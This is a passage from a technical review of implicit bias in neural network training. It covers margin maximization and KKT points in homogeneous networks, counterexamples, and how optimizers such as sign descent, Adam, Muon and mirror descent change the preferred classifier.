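The smoothing is necessary because the ordinary margin can fall for a while. A linear classifier, which is homogeneous of order 1, shows this. Suppose the training data are one example at (1, 0) and a hundred copies of one at (0, 1), all with positive labels, and gradient flow on the exponential loss starts from the weights (5, 5.5). The single example has the smallest score, but the hundred copies dominate the gradient, so the second weight grows faster at first. Between times 0 and 10, the normalized margin falls from 0.67 to 0.58 while the smoothed margin rises from 0.12 to 0.28. Both later approach 0.71, the largest possible value.

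### Growth and rotation

The proof splits the motion of the weights into two parts. One part lengthens the weight vector, and the other turns it. The split is useful because of Euler's identity for homogeneous functions. If a score q satisfies q(cθ) = c^L q(θ), then differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

∇q(θ)·θ = L q(θ).

Let ρ be the norm of the weights, g the speed at which it grows, and r the speed of the weights perpendicular to their current direction. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, g² + r². With the exponential loss, the velocity of the weights is the sum of the gradients ∇qₙ, each multiplied by e^(−qₙ). Taking the inner product with θ and applying Euler's identity gives

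ρg = L Σ e^(−qₙ) qₙ ≥ L · loss · log(1/loss).

The inequality holds because every score is at least log(1/loss), and the factors e^(−qₙ) add up to the loss.

The logarithm of the smoothed margin is log log(1/loss) − L log ρ, so its rate of change is

(g² + r²) / (loss · log(1/loss)) − Lg/ρ.

The inequality above shows that the first term is at least L(g² + r²)/(ρg) = Lg/ρ + Lr²/(ρg). The growth terms cancel, so the rate is at least Lr²/(ρg), which is never negative. Growth therefore cannot lower the smoothed margin, and any rotation raises it.

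The same inequality leads to the KKT conditions. The smoothed margin has an upper bound, which limits how much the weights can rotate as they grow. So there are arbitrarily late times when they rotate very little compared with their growth. At those times the velocity is almost parallel to θ, so θ is almost a positive combination of the gradients ∇qₙ. The examples with the smallest scores dominate this combination, as they do in the linear proof, where the training examples themselves take the place of the gradients. The KKT conditions of the margin problem therefore hold approximately.

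Lyu and Li also found that the loss falls in proportion to 1/(t (log t)^(2 − 2/L)) and the norm of the weights grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/L). At L = 1 these are the rates for linear models, 1/t and log t. The norm grows more slowly in a deeper network because the score grows as the norm to the power L. For a five-layer network, squaring the training time increases the norm by only about 15 percent.

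The results extend to the logistic loss and to multi-class cross-entropy. For ReLU networks, however, they cover only gradient flow, because the version for gradient descent with finite steps requires the output to be twice continuously differentiable away from θ = 0. Networks with the activation z² meet this condition, but ReLU networks do not, because ReLU has a kink at zero. Lyu and Li listed gradient descent with finite steps on networks with kinks as an open problem. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) addresses this problem for the late phase of training and finds that the limit directions are again those of KKT points if the normalized margin has a positive limit.

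### Whether the direction settles

Lyu and Li's theorem describes limit directions, which the weights approach again and again. It does not rule out that there are many such directions and that the weights move among them forever. Lyu and Li constructed an example of this, a smooth homogeneous function based on the "Mexican hat" (a surface with a spiral valley), and showed that gradient flow on it circles endlessly. A network that behaved this way would keep changing its predictions however long it trained.

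*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) ruled this out for the usual homogeneous networks by proving that the path of the normalized weights, θ/‖θ‖, has finite length, so the direction converges. The proof also requires definability, a condition that excludes functions that oscillate endlessly. Networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers satisfy it, but the Mexican hat example does not. Each training example's normalized score therefore also converges.

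If the gradients of the scores also vary smoothly enough, the negative gradient of the loss ends up pointing in the same direction as the weights, a property Ji and Telgarsky call alignment. Convergence to KKT points alone does not imply alignment. It holds for squared ReLUs but has not been proved for ordinary ones.

They tested convergence on CIFAR-10 with a version of AlexNet, an early image network, from which they had removed the biases. The normalized scores of the training images converged, as the theorem predicts. The scores also converged in an unmodified DenseNet, which falls outside the theory because it has biases and skip connections. Convergence in direction may therefore hold for more networks than the proof covers, but these runs do not show whether the limit has a large margin.

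### Long training on MNIST

To test whether the margin keeps growing, Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network, with biases only in its first layer, on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a constant step size of 0.01, the network fitted the training images after about 100 epochs, but its normalized margin had reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ by the end. To compensate for the shrinking gradient, they then made the step size inversely proportional to the current loss, with a factor that rose after each successful epoch and fell after a failed attempt. With this schedule, the margin after 10,000 epochs was about 1.2 × 10⁻³, between six and seven times as large.

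For these measurements they divided the smallest score by the product of the layers' norms instead of by ‖θ‖^L, and a similar theorem covers that version. The run with the loss-based schedule went as follows:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
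| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

The final loss is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Lyu and Li rewrote the calculation in terms of the ratio between successive losses. The margin also grew in a network with biases in every layer and in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The margin rose about twentyfold between epochs 38 and 10,000, but test accuracy did not improve. Lyu and Li acknowledge this gap between margin-based generalization bounds and the errors they measured. They did find that robustness, measured as the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean distance, that makes the network misclassify it, improved noticeably up to epoch 935 but little over the remaining 9,000 epochs. The theory predicts some improvement because this distance is at least the normalized margin divided by a bound on how fast the normalized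 output can change with the input.

These experiments confirm that the margin grows, but they cannot show how close it comes to the maximum, because no one knows the largest possible margin for a network of this size.

### A KKT point that is not even a local optimum

Since the margin problem for a network is not convex, a KKT point need not solve it. Summaries of Lyu and Li's result sometimes leave this out. For example, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, describes the maximum-margin result for linear models as "extended to homogeneous deep nets."

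Vardi, Shamir and Srebro's example shows that the difference matters. Their network has two hidden ReLU units, or neurons, and computes

v₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂·x).

The training data are the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled positive. A neuron is active on an input x if w·x is positive. Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both inputs with a positive output weight v₁, while the second starts out active on neither.

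The second neuron then outputs zero on both training inputs, and so does every small variation of it. Its gradient is zero, and its weights never change. The first neuron has to fit both inputs by itself. The horizontal parts of the two inputs work against each other, so only the vertical part of w₁ grows without limit, and the direction of w₁ converges to (0, 1). Under gradient flow the difference ‖w₁‖² − v₁² stays constant, so as both terms grow, ‖w₁‖ and v₁ become equal in proportion. The second neuron's weights become negligible by comparison. Rescaled so that the smallest score is 1, the limit is

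w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0), v₂ = 0.

Each input has a score of 2 × (2 × ¼) = 1, and the squared norm is 4 + 4 = 8.

Giving each input its own neuron achieves the same margin with a smaller norm. If w₁ points toward (1, ¼) and w₂ toward (−1, ¼), each neuron is active only on its own input. The inputs have length √17/4, about 1.03, so a neuron must have ‖w‖·v = 4/√17 ≈ 0.97 to give its input a score of 1. With ‖w‖ = v, each neuron contributes about 1.94 to the squared norm, for a total of 3.88, which is the smallest possible. The normalized margins are 1/8 = 0.125 for gradient flow and 1/3.88 ≈ 0.258 for the optimum.

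The limit is not even a local optimum, because arbitrarily small changes to it can reduce the norm while both scores stay at 1. One such change moves the first neuron to w₁ = (0.05, 1.8), leaves v₁ = 2, and sets w₂ = (−0.447, 0) and v₂ = 0.447. The first neuron now gives the two inputs scores of 1 and 0.8, and the second neuron adds the missing 0.2 to the second score. The squared norm falls from 8 to 7.64.

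The KKT conditions still hold at the limit. They require the weights to be a positive combination of the gradients of the scores. The first neuron satisfies this with a multiplier of 2 on each input. For the second neuron, the gradient is proportional to v₂ with respect to w₂ and equals ReLU(w₂·x) with respect to v₂. Both are zero when w₂ and v₂ are zero, so the condition reduces to 0 = 0. The benefit of using the second neuron depends on the product of its two weights, and first-order conditions do not account for products of small changes.

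Lyu and Li describe KKT points in a way that shows the same limitation. The limit is the exact maximum-margin solution of a linear SVM whose features are the slopes of the network's output with respect to each of its weights, measured at the limit. In the two-neuron example, every feature belonging to the second neuron is zero, so the SVM cannot use that neuron. Training finds the largest margin for the features it ends with, but other features might allow a larger one.

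Lyu and Li cite a 2019 result by Wei and colleagues on homogeneous networks trained with an explicit penalty on the squared norm of the weights. As the penalty goes to zero, the direction of the weights that minimize the penalized loss reaches the maximum margin. Gradient descent and a vanishing penalty lead to the same direction for linear classifiers, but they can lead to different directions for networks because gradient flow may never find the weights that minimize the penalized loss.

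### How likely the bad start is, and how large the gap can be

Here, unlike in the linear case, the limit depends on where training starts. Vardi and colleagues say that standard random initializations produce the bad start with constant probability, though for this dataset that probability is small. The bad start needs one neuron to be active on both inputs and the other to be inactive on both. If the starting weights have no preferred direction, each of these has a probability of 7.8 percent, because the suitable directions span about 28 of 360 degrees. The active neuron also needs a positive output weight, which has a probability of one half. Together these give about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent if the neurons can swap roles. Slight changes to the inputs do not remove the problem.

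The gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the inputs are (1, h) and (−1, h), which point in nearly opposite directions when h is small. A single neuron that fits both needs a squared norm of 2/h, while two neurons need only 4/√(1 + h²). At h = 0.01 these are 200 and about 4, so gradient flow from the bad start reaches only about a fiftieth of the largest margin. In this family of examples, however, the bad start becomes less likely as the gap grows, because a neuron has to point almost straight up to be active on both inputs. At h = 0.01 the probability of the bad start is about 1 in 100,000.

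Extra neurons can also make the bad KKT point harder to reach from a random start, but they do not remove it. With ten neurons and the original inputs, the probability that every neuron starts either active on both inputs or active on neither is less than one in a hundred million. To construct the bad point in a wider network, we can split a neuron into two copies and divide all its weights by √2. Each copy then contributes half of the original output and half of the original squared norm, so the totals are unchanged. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) proves that this splitting turns KKT points of a smaller network into KKT points of a wider one.

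### Where the limit is optimal

Vardi and colleagues worked out which margin guarantees hold for several kinds of network when gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss reaches a small enough loss. In the table, "global" means that the limit always has the largest possible margin, and "local" means that no small change improves the margin, although a distant solution may be better. "Neither" means that in some cases the limit is not even a local optimum. A linear network has no ReLUs.

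| Network | Condition at the limit | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | None | Global | Neither |
| Two layers, some connections may be missing | None | Neither | Neither |
| Two layers, some connections may be missing | No hidden neuron has all-zero incoming weights | Global | Neither |
| Two layers, some connections may be missing | Every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every training example | Global | Local |
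| Two layers, convolutional | Same nonzero-input condition | Neither | Neither |
| Three or more layers, some connections may be missing | Same nonzero-input condition | Neither | Neither |
| Any depth, changing one layer at a time | None | Global | Neither |
| Any depth, changing one layer at a time | Same nonzero-input condition | Global | Local |

The strongest positive result is for fully connected linear networks. Such a network computes a linear classifier, but gradient flow on its matrices follows a different path from gradient flow on the classifier itself. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the product of the matrices still converges in direction to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. Each matrix approaches rank 1, and neighbouring matrices align so that, in the limit, their product is as large as their norms allow. Earlier proofs had to assume that the direction converges or that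 the support vectors span the input space.

Vardi and colleagues showed that the weights as a whole also solve the margin problem. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and for a given product of norms, the sum of the squared norms is smallest when the norms are equal. Under gradient flow, the matrices line up, so the norm of their product reaches its upper bound. The differences between the layers' squared norms stay constant during training, so the ratios between the norms approach 1 as the norms grow. Fully connected linear networks therefore select the same classifier whatever their depth.

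Two-layer linear networks with missing connections show why an all-zero neuron is a problem. We can replace each neuron's incoming weights w and output weight v with the single vector u = vw. The margin problem then becomes minimizing the sum of the norms ‖u‖ under linear constraints, which is convex. If every u is nonzero, a KKT point of the original problem is also a KKT point of the convex problem, so it is optimal. If some u is zero, the original conditions hold automatically for that neuron, but the convex problem still imposes a condition that may fail.

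An example is the network a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, trained on the single input (1, 2) with a positive label. If a₂ and b₂ both start at zero, they stay there, and the limit has a squared norm of 2, whereas using only x₂ would need a squared norm of 1. A random start would almost never contain two exact zeros.

ReLU networks can fail to maximize the margin even when no neuron is zero. Vardi and colleagues take four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all with positive labels, and four neurons that each start in the direction of one input. By symmetry the neurons keep their directions, and the limit has a squared norm of 8. Two neurons in the directions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would fit all four inputs with a squared norm of 5.66. Each of the four neurons has a pre-activation of exactly zero on two of the examples, which is where the ReLU has its kink. If no neuron is at a kink on any example,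 the limit of a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights is at least a local optimum.

Most of the negative entries use hand-picked starting points, often with exact zeros or perfect symmetry. Apart from their claim about the first two-neuron example, Vardi and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to reach these limits from a random start. The table therefore shows which general theorems are false, but not how often ordinary training ends at a poor KKT point.

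### Nonlinear networks that do reach the maximum

Some theorems prove more by restricting the data or the width. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied two-layer Leaky ReLU networks with the logistic loss on data that are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that whenever x is a training input with one label, −x is a training input with the other. On such data, every network with the largest margin computes the maximum-margin linear classifier. If the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow converges to this classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m − 1)) for a network with m hidden neurons, which is 50 percent for two neurons and 99.8 percent for ten.

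Their proof follows training from the beginning, whereas Lyu and Li's starts only after the network has fitted the data. While the weights are tiny, the neurons hardly affect one another, and each turns toward the average of the training inputs, weighted by their labels, or toward the opposite direction. The network then behaves almost like one with two neurons, one for each direction, and that smaller network provably reaches the largest margin. The argument fails if all the neurons turn the same way, which is the event the probability bound excludes.

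Symmetry is essential here. Lyu and colleagues showed that adding three examples to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow from small weights converge to a classifier with a linear decision boundary and a margin below the maximum. All three examples have positive labels. One lies far out in the maximum-margin direction w*, and the other two lie close to the decision boundary, far out in opposite directions along it. The first example pulls the neurons toward w* early in training, and they stay there. A network with a bent decision boundary could have a larger margin, so in this case a preference for simple functions works against a large margin.

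Phuong and Lampert proved a positive result for ordinary ReLUs on data where any training example, multiplied by its label (±1) and used as a weight vector, separates the two classes. Lyu and colleagues point out that every KKT direction has the largest margin on such data.

Chizat and Bach proved in 2020 that gradient flow on infinitely wide two-layer networks with squared ReLUs maximizes the margin, assuming that the relevant directions converge. Ji and Telgarsky obtained an approximate version for finite networks in which only the hidden layer trains and the output signs are fixed. If at some time every neuron is within ε of its final direction, and the neurons of each sign come within ε of every possible direction, then the final margin is within 4ε of the best that any width could achieve. The number of neurons needed to cover every direction this closely grows exponentially with the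 input dimension, so the condition is realistic only for low-dimensional inputs.

More recent extensions also reach the weaker kind of conclusion. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) states its results for those two optimizers in terms of KKT conditions because the margin problem is not convex. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves convergence to KKT points for networks that are approximately homogeneous when their weights are large. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves convergence to KKT points of a different optimization problem for another family of training algorithms.

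## 2018–2026: how the preferred solution changes with the optimizer and the network

The margins discussed so far divide the smallest score by the Euclidean norm of the weights. This norm comes from gradient descent, not from the data or the loss, and other optimizers lead to classifiers that maximize the margin in other norms. In 2018, Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers trained with steepest descent, a family of algorithms.

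### Three optimizers and one training example

A steepest descent algorithm moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of distance, and each choice of norm for measuring distance gives a different algorithm. With the Euclidean norm, the direction is the negative gradient, so the algorithm is gradient descent. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of all the weights' movements, so the loss falls fastest when only the weight with the steepest slope moves. This is coordinate descent. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest movement by any one weight, so moving every weight by the same amount covers no more distance than moving one. All the weights therefore move by the same amount, each in whichever direction lowers the loss. This is sign descent, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

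Suppose the training data consist of one positive example at (2, 1) and the weights start at zero. The negative gradient always points along (2, 1), so each algorithm moves the weights in a straight line. All three classify the example correctly and drive the loss to zero, but they don't all classify the new input (−1, 1.5) the same way.

| Optimizer | Direction of the weights | ℓ₂ margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ₁ margin | Prediction on (−1, 1.5) |
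|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.67 | Negative |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | 1.5 | Positive |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | Negative |

Each algorithm has the largest margin in its own norm.

### The steepest-descent theorem

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that the margin, measured in the algorithm's norm, converges to the largest possible value for any norm, any linearly separable dataset and any starting point. The theorem assumes the exponential loss and bounded, sufficiently small steps. If only one direction achieves the largest margin, the weights converge to that direction. Under the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, many directions can achieve it. With a single data point at (1, 0), for instance, every direction (1, c) with c between −1 and 1 has the largest ℓ∞ margin.

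The proof compares how fast the scores and the weights grow. It is simplest in continuous time, with the weights moving at speed 1 in the chosen norm. Let γ be the largest margin and w* the weights of norm 1 that achieve it. The negative gradient of the exponential loss is the sum of the examples x, each multiplied by e^(−score). Since w*·x is at least γ for every example, moving along w* would lower the loss at a rate of at least γ times the loss. Steepest descent lowers it at least as fast, so log(1/loss) grows at a rate of at least γ. The smallest score is at least log(1/loss), so after time t it is at least γt plus a constant. The norm of the weights is at most t plus a constant, so the ratio of the smallest score to the norm approaches γ.

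Without a limit on step size, coordinate descent can converge to a direction that does not have the largest ℓ₁ margin. This can happen with exact line search, which moves each chosen weight to the point of lowest loss and can therefore take arbitrarily large steps.

No such theorem holds for squared error. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the ℓ₄⸝₃ norm on two examples with three inputs each. It fit both examples exactly, but the solution it reached depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps that solution did not have the smallest ℓ₄⸝₃ norm among exact fits. Under the exponential loss, the effect of the early steps becomes negligible as the weights grow, as does the effect of the starting point in gradient descent.

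With some optimizers, the early steps still matter as the weights grow. AdaGrad divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running total of that weight's squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these totals stay finite under the exponential loss, so early training permanently affects how fast the weights change relative to each other. In the earlier example at (2, 1), with a step size of 0.1 and both totals starting at 1, the ratio w₁/w₂ approaches about 1.1 from the weights (0, 0) but about 1.8 from (1, 1). The prediction on (−1, 1.5) changes at a ratio of 1.5, so the two starting points lead to different predictions.

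### Adam on separable data

Adam, a standard optimizer for large language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in 2024 that Adam also selects the largest ℓ∞ margin on linearly separable data with two classes.

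Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended this to any number of classes and the cross-entropy loss. The weights then form a matrix with one row per class. The margin is the smallest gap between the score of the correct class and that of any other class, divided by the largest absolute entry of the matrix. Their theorem for Adam assumes the following:

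- The data are linearly separable.
- The step size decreases to zero slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, for example in proportion to 1/√t. A further technical condition holds for such schedules.
- No entry of the first gradient is zero.
- Adam runs without its stability constant, a small number that implementations add to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

With suitable step-size schedules, the gap to the largest margin shrinks roughly like t^(−1/3) for Adam and t^(−1/2) for sign descent. For gradient descent with a constant step size, the gap shrinks only like 1/log t, because the steps get smaller along with the gradient.

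Adam's stability constant changes the limit because the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than the constant. The denominator is then almost constant, so each step is roughly proportional to the averaged gradient, as in gradient descent with momentum. Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that a version of Adam with the constant but without momentum approaches KKT points for the Euclidean margin in homogeneous networks. In experiments with the constant, Fan and colleagues saw the weights first move toward the largest ℓ∞ margin and later shift toward the largest Euclidean margin.

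The second phase can take an extremely long time. Without its averaging, Adam becomes sign descent with a stability constant. Suppose we train this version on the example at (2, 1) with the exponential loss, a learning rate of 0.001 and a constant of 10⁻⁸. The gradient shrinks to about the size of the constant after 6,000 steps, when both weights are near 6. From then on, the weights grow only logarithmically. The prediction on (−1, 1.5) changes from positive to negative, as it would under gradient descent, only after roughly 10¹⁶ steps. For training of any realistic length, the theorem without the constant describes the result better here.

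These theorems apply when each gradient is computed from the whole training set. Baek and colleagues found in 2025 that Adam can reach a different solution when it processes batches of examples in a fixed order.

### Spectral descent and Muon

Some optimizers treat the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of numbers. Spectral descent keeps the singular vectors of the gradient matrix and sets its nonzero singular values to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, does approximately the same with a running average of the gradients. Others have scaled it up to large language models.

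The example at (2, 1) has a matrix counterpart. Suppose the only training input is the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent moves the weights along that matrix, which gives the largest margin for a given Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of all the entries). Spectral descent moves them along the identity matrix, which gives the largest margin for a given spectral norm.

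Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent selects the largest spectral-norm margin on separable data with several classes. As with sign descent, the theorem assumes bounded data and a decreasing step size, and the rate is the same. The final version of their paper, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, adds algorithms with momentum, including Muon. Both theorems assume that the algorithm sets the singular values to exactly 1.

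Real implementations of Muon do not, because the exact calculation is expensive for large matrices. They divide the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a stabilizer ε, 10⁻⁷ by default. They then apply a polynomial to the result five times, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. Each round changes every singular value s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵,

which moves all but the tiniest singular values into a range around 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with a fixed number of rounds and a positive stabilizer, Muon on a linear classifier converges to the direction with the largest Frobenius margin. In the long run it therefore selects the same classifier as gradient descent.

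The cause is again the shrinking gradient. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the division leaves only tiny singular values. For these, the terms in s³ and s⁵ are negligible, so five rounds multiply every singular value by about 3.4445⁵ ≈ 485, and the step is nearly a multiple of the gradient. The error at each step is at most proportional to the squared norm of the gradient, and these errors have a finite sum. Muon's weights therefore stay within a bounded distance of the weights in a run of gradient descent. Since both grow without limit, they have the same limiting direction.

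The theorem covers the logistic and exponential losses, and for the logistic loss it also covers momentum. Its step-size conditions are strict. For the logistic loss without momentum and with Muon's default settings, the step size must be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the largest training input has norm 1. In experiments with the exponential loss, Wu and colleagues used a step size of 0.05, above their theorem's limit for that loss, and the weights still approached the Frobenius direction. The weights approached it sooner when the stabilizer was larger.

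Removing the stabilizer does not restore the spectral result. On the diagonal example, the ratio of the first diagonal weight to the second is 2 for the Frobenius direction and 1 for the spectral one. Without a stabilizer, five rounds of Muon's quintic polynomial give a ratio of about 0.62, so the singular value that started smaller ends up larger. With the cubic polynomial 1.5s − 0.5s³, one round gives 1.57 and five rounds give 1.00002. The cubic converges to 1 from any s between 0 and 1, but the quintic keeps fluctuating.

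| Newton–Schulz rounds per step | Polynomial | Stabilizer | Limiting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Either | Positive constant | Largest Frobenius margin |
| Fixed | Either | None | Neither, on some datasets |
| Taken to infinity | Cubic | None or positive constant | Largest spectral margin |
| Taken to infinity | Quintic | None | May not exist |
| Growing like log t | Cubic | Positive constant | Largest spectral margin |
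| Growing like log t | Quintic | Random multiple of the gradient's norm | Largest spectral margin |

The results in the last two rows also require step sizes that shrink like 1/t. For the cubic polynomial, the number of rounds in the theorem reaches 63 by step 300,000. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the quintic polynomial can recover the spectral margin with a constant stabilizer.

These results apply to linear classifiers trained with gradients from the full training set, and the first row describes only the very late phase of training. While the gradient is much larger than 10⁻⁷, the stabilizer has almost no effect, and the second row describes Muon better. Muon does not necessarily move toward either maximum-margin direction while the gradient is that large.

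### The same optimizers on networks

For homogeneous networks, Tsilivis and colleagues showed that steepest descent in any norm approaches KKT points of the corresponding margin problem, as Lyu and Li had shown for gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends this to algorithms with momentum. Adam approaches a KKT point for the ℓ∞ norm of all the weights, and Muon approaches one for the largest spectral norm of any layer.

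In practice, Muon often trains the weight matrices while Adam trains the remaining weights. The norm for this combination is the larger of the ℓ∞ norm of Adam's weights and the largest spectral norm among Muon's matrices, with the spectral norm multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. This ratio, which engineers usually tune for speed, therefore helps determine which solution training reaches.

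The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous and its output has continuous derivatives with respect to the weights. Squared ReLUs qualify, but ordinary ReLUs do not.
- Training runs in continuous time. The learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the order of homogeneity, but its total is infinite. For L = 2, this means falling faster than 1/√t. A two-layer network with squared ReLUs has L = 3, so its learning rate must fall faster than t^(−2/3).
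- The direction of the weights converges, and the margin in the limit is positive. For gradient flow Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence, but for Adam and Muon it is still an assumption.
- Adam has no stability constant and no gradient entry is zero at the very start. Muon sets the singular values to exactly 1.

The learning rate has to fall so that the running averages can keep up with the shrinking gradient. The averages are then close to the current gradient for every weight whose gradient is not relatively tiny, and momentum makes no difference in the limit.

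To test the predictions, the researchers trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Among the optimizers tested, gradient descent with normalized steps reached the largest Euclidean margin. Adam and Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, had the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon had the largest margin in its own norm. This held for both ordinary and squared ReLUs. For ordinary ReLUs, the theorem would also need the gradients of the scores to settle down, which they did not appear to do, so the pattern may be more general than the proof. The optimizers differed as predicted, but the experiments don't show how close any of them came to the largest possible margin.

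### Mirror flow

Mirror descent changes the geometry in another way. It takes the gradient step on a transformed version of the weights and then transforms them back. The transformation is the gradient of a strictly convex function R, called the potential. In continuous time this gives mirror flow,

d∇R(w)/dt = −∇L(w),

which is gradient flow when R(w) = ½‖w‖².

Unlike steepest descent, mirror descent has a simple theorem for linear models with squared error. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that it reaches the perfect fit x closest to the starting point x₀, with distance measured by the Bregman divergence R(x) − R(x₀) − ∇R(x₀)·(x − x₀). This holds for every sequence of step sizes that leads to a perfect fit. The reason is the same as for gradient descent, except that the weights transformed by ∇R, rather than the weights themselves, move only along combinations of the training inputs.

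The earlier example with x₁ = u₁² and x₂ = u₂² is a case of this, and it shows that changing the network can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. Gradient flow on u changes each xᵢ at a rate of −4xᵢ times the slope of the loss. Apart from the factor of 4, this is mirror flow with the potential Σ(xᵢ log xᵢ − xᵢ), whose gradient is the logarithm of each weight. From the start (1, 1), the logarithms stay proportional to the training input (1, 2), so x₂ = x₁². Combined with x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, this gives the same end point as before, (1.35, 1.82).

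*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that, for classification with the exponential loss, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of a margin problem. The norm in that problem is the "horizon function", which describes the shape of the potential's level sets far from the origin. The theorem assumes that the loss falls below 1 at some point and that the potential is a sum of separate terms for the layers. The potential must also grow like a power of the weights when they are large, up to slowly varying factors, and satisfy technical conditions on its smoothness and curvature.

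One potential in the paper, the hyperbolic entropy, has gradient arcsinh(wᵢ/√λ) for each weight wᵢ, with λ > 0. Its horizon function is the ℓ₁ norm for every λ. Another potential is based on the p-th power of the ℓₚ norm, with p at least 2, and its horizon function is the ℓₚ norm. In the example with the point (2, 1), the hyperbolic entropy leads to the direction (1, 0), as coordinate descent does. The potential with p = 3 and no smoothing term leads to the direction (√2, 1), which gives a positive prediction on (−1, 1.5).

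Potentials with the same limit can approach it at very different speeds. For the hyperbolic entropy on this example, starting from zero, the two weights are √λ sinh(2a) and √λ sinh(a), where a grows during training, and their ratio should go to infinity. When the loss has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio is about 48 for λ = 10⁻⁴ and 4.8 for λ = 1. For λ = 10⁴ it is still 2.0, the same as for gradient descent. The paper proves that convergence can be exponentially slow.

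The choice of potential also affects how many hidden neurons the network uses. In an experiment where a two-layer network learned from the outputs of another network, the hyperbolic entropy potential concentrated the weight on a few neurons, while the potential with p = 3 kept all of them active.

### Networks that are not homogeneous

Changing the network can also change the norm, even if the optimizer is still gradient descent. Gradient descent on a fully connected linear network of any depth selects the ordinary Euclidean maximum-margin classifier. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues showed that when a linear convolutional network has filters as wide as the input, the selected classifier instead relates to a penalty on the Fourier coefficients of its weights. With L layers, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute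 values, each raised to the power 2/L. For two layers this is the ℓ₁ norm, which favours classifiers built from few frequencies. Both kinds of network can express every linear classifier, so the difference comes from how the layers combine their weights.

These linear networks are homogeneous, but most networks in use are not, because they have biases, skip connections or activations such as GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* covers networks that become homogeneous when their weights are large. If we multiply all the weights in the earlier example, v·ReLU(wx) + b, by r and divide the output by r², the bias term goes to zero as r goes to infinity. This leaves v·ReLU(wx), which is called the "homogenization" of the network.

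The exact condition, near-homogeneity of order M, limits how far the network's output Φ may deviate from Euler's identity, ∇Φ·θ = MΦ. The difference between the two sides must be at most a polynomial in ‖θ‖ of degree M − 1. In the example, M = 2 and the difference is −b, whose absolute value is at most ‖θ‖.

The theorem also requires training to reach a lower loss than in the homogeneous case. With n examples, Lyu and Li's analysis applies once the average exponential loss is below 1/n. For the network with an output bias, the threshold is e^(−‖θ‖)/n, which is about 150 times smaller if the weights have norm 5. Below this threshold, every score exceeds ‖θ‖. The bias alone cannot produce such scores, so the homogeneous part must already classify every example correctly.

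From that point on, a corrected version of the normalized margin increases under gradient flow, and the direction of the weights converges. If the gradient of the output is continuous and also becomes homogeneous for large weights, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the homogenization. The same results hold for gradient descent with any constant step size η if the output is twice differentiable and the loss first falls below a threshold that shrinks like 1/η.

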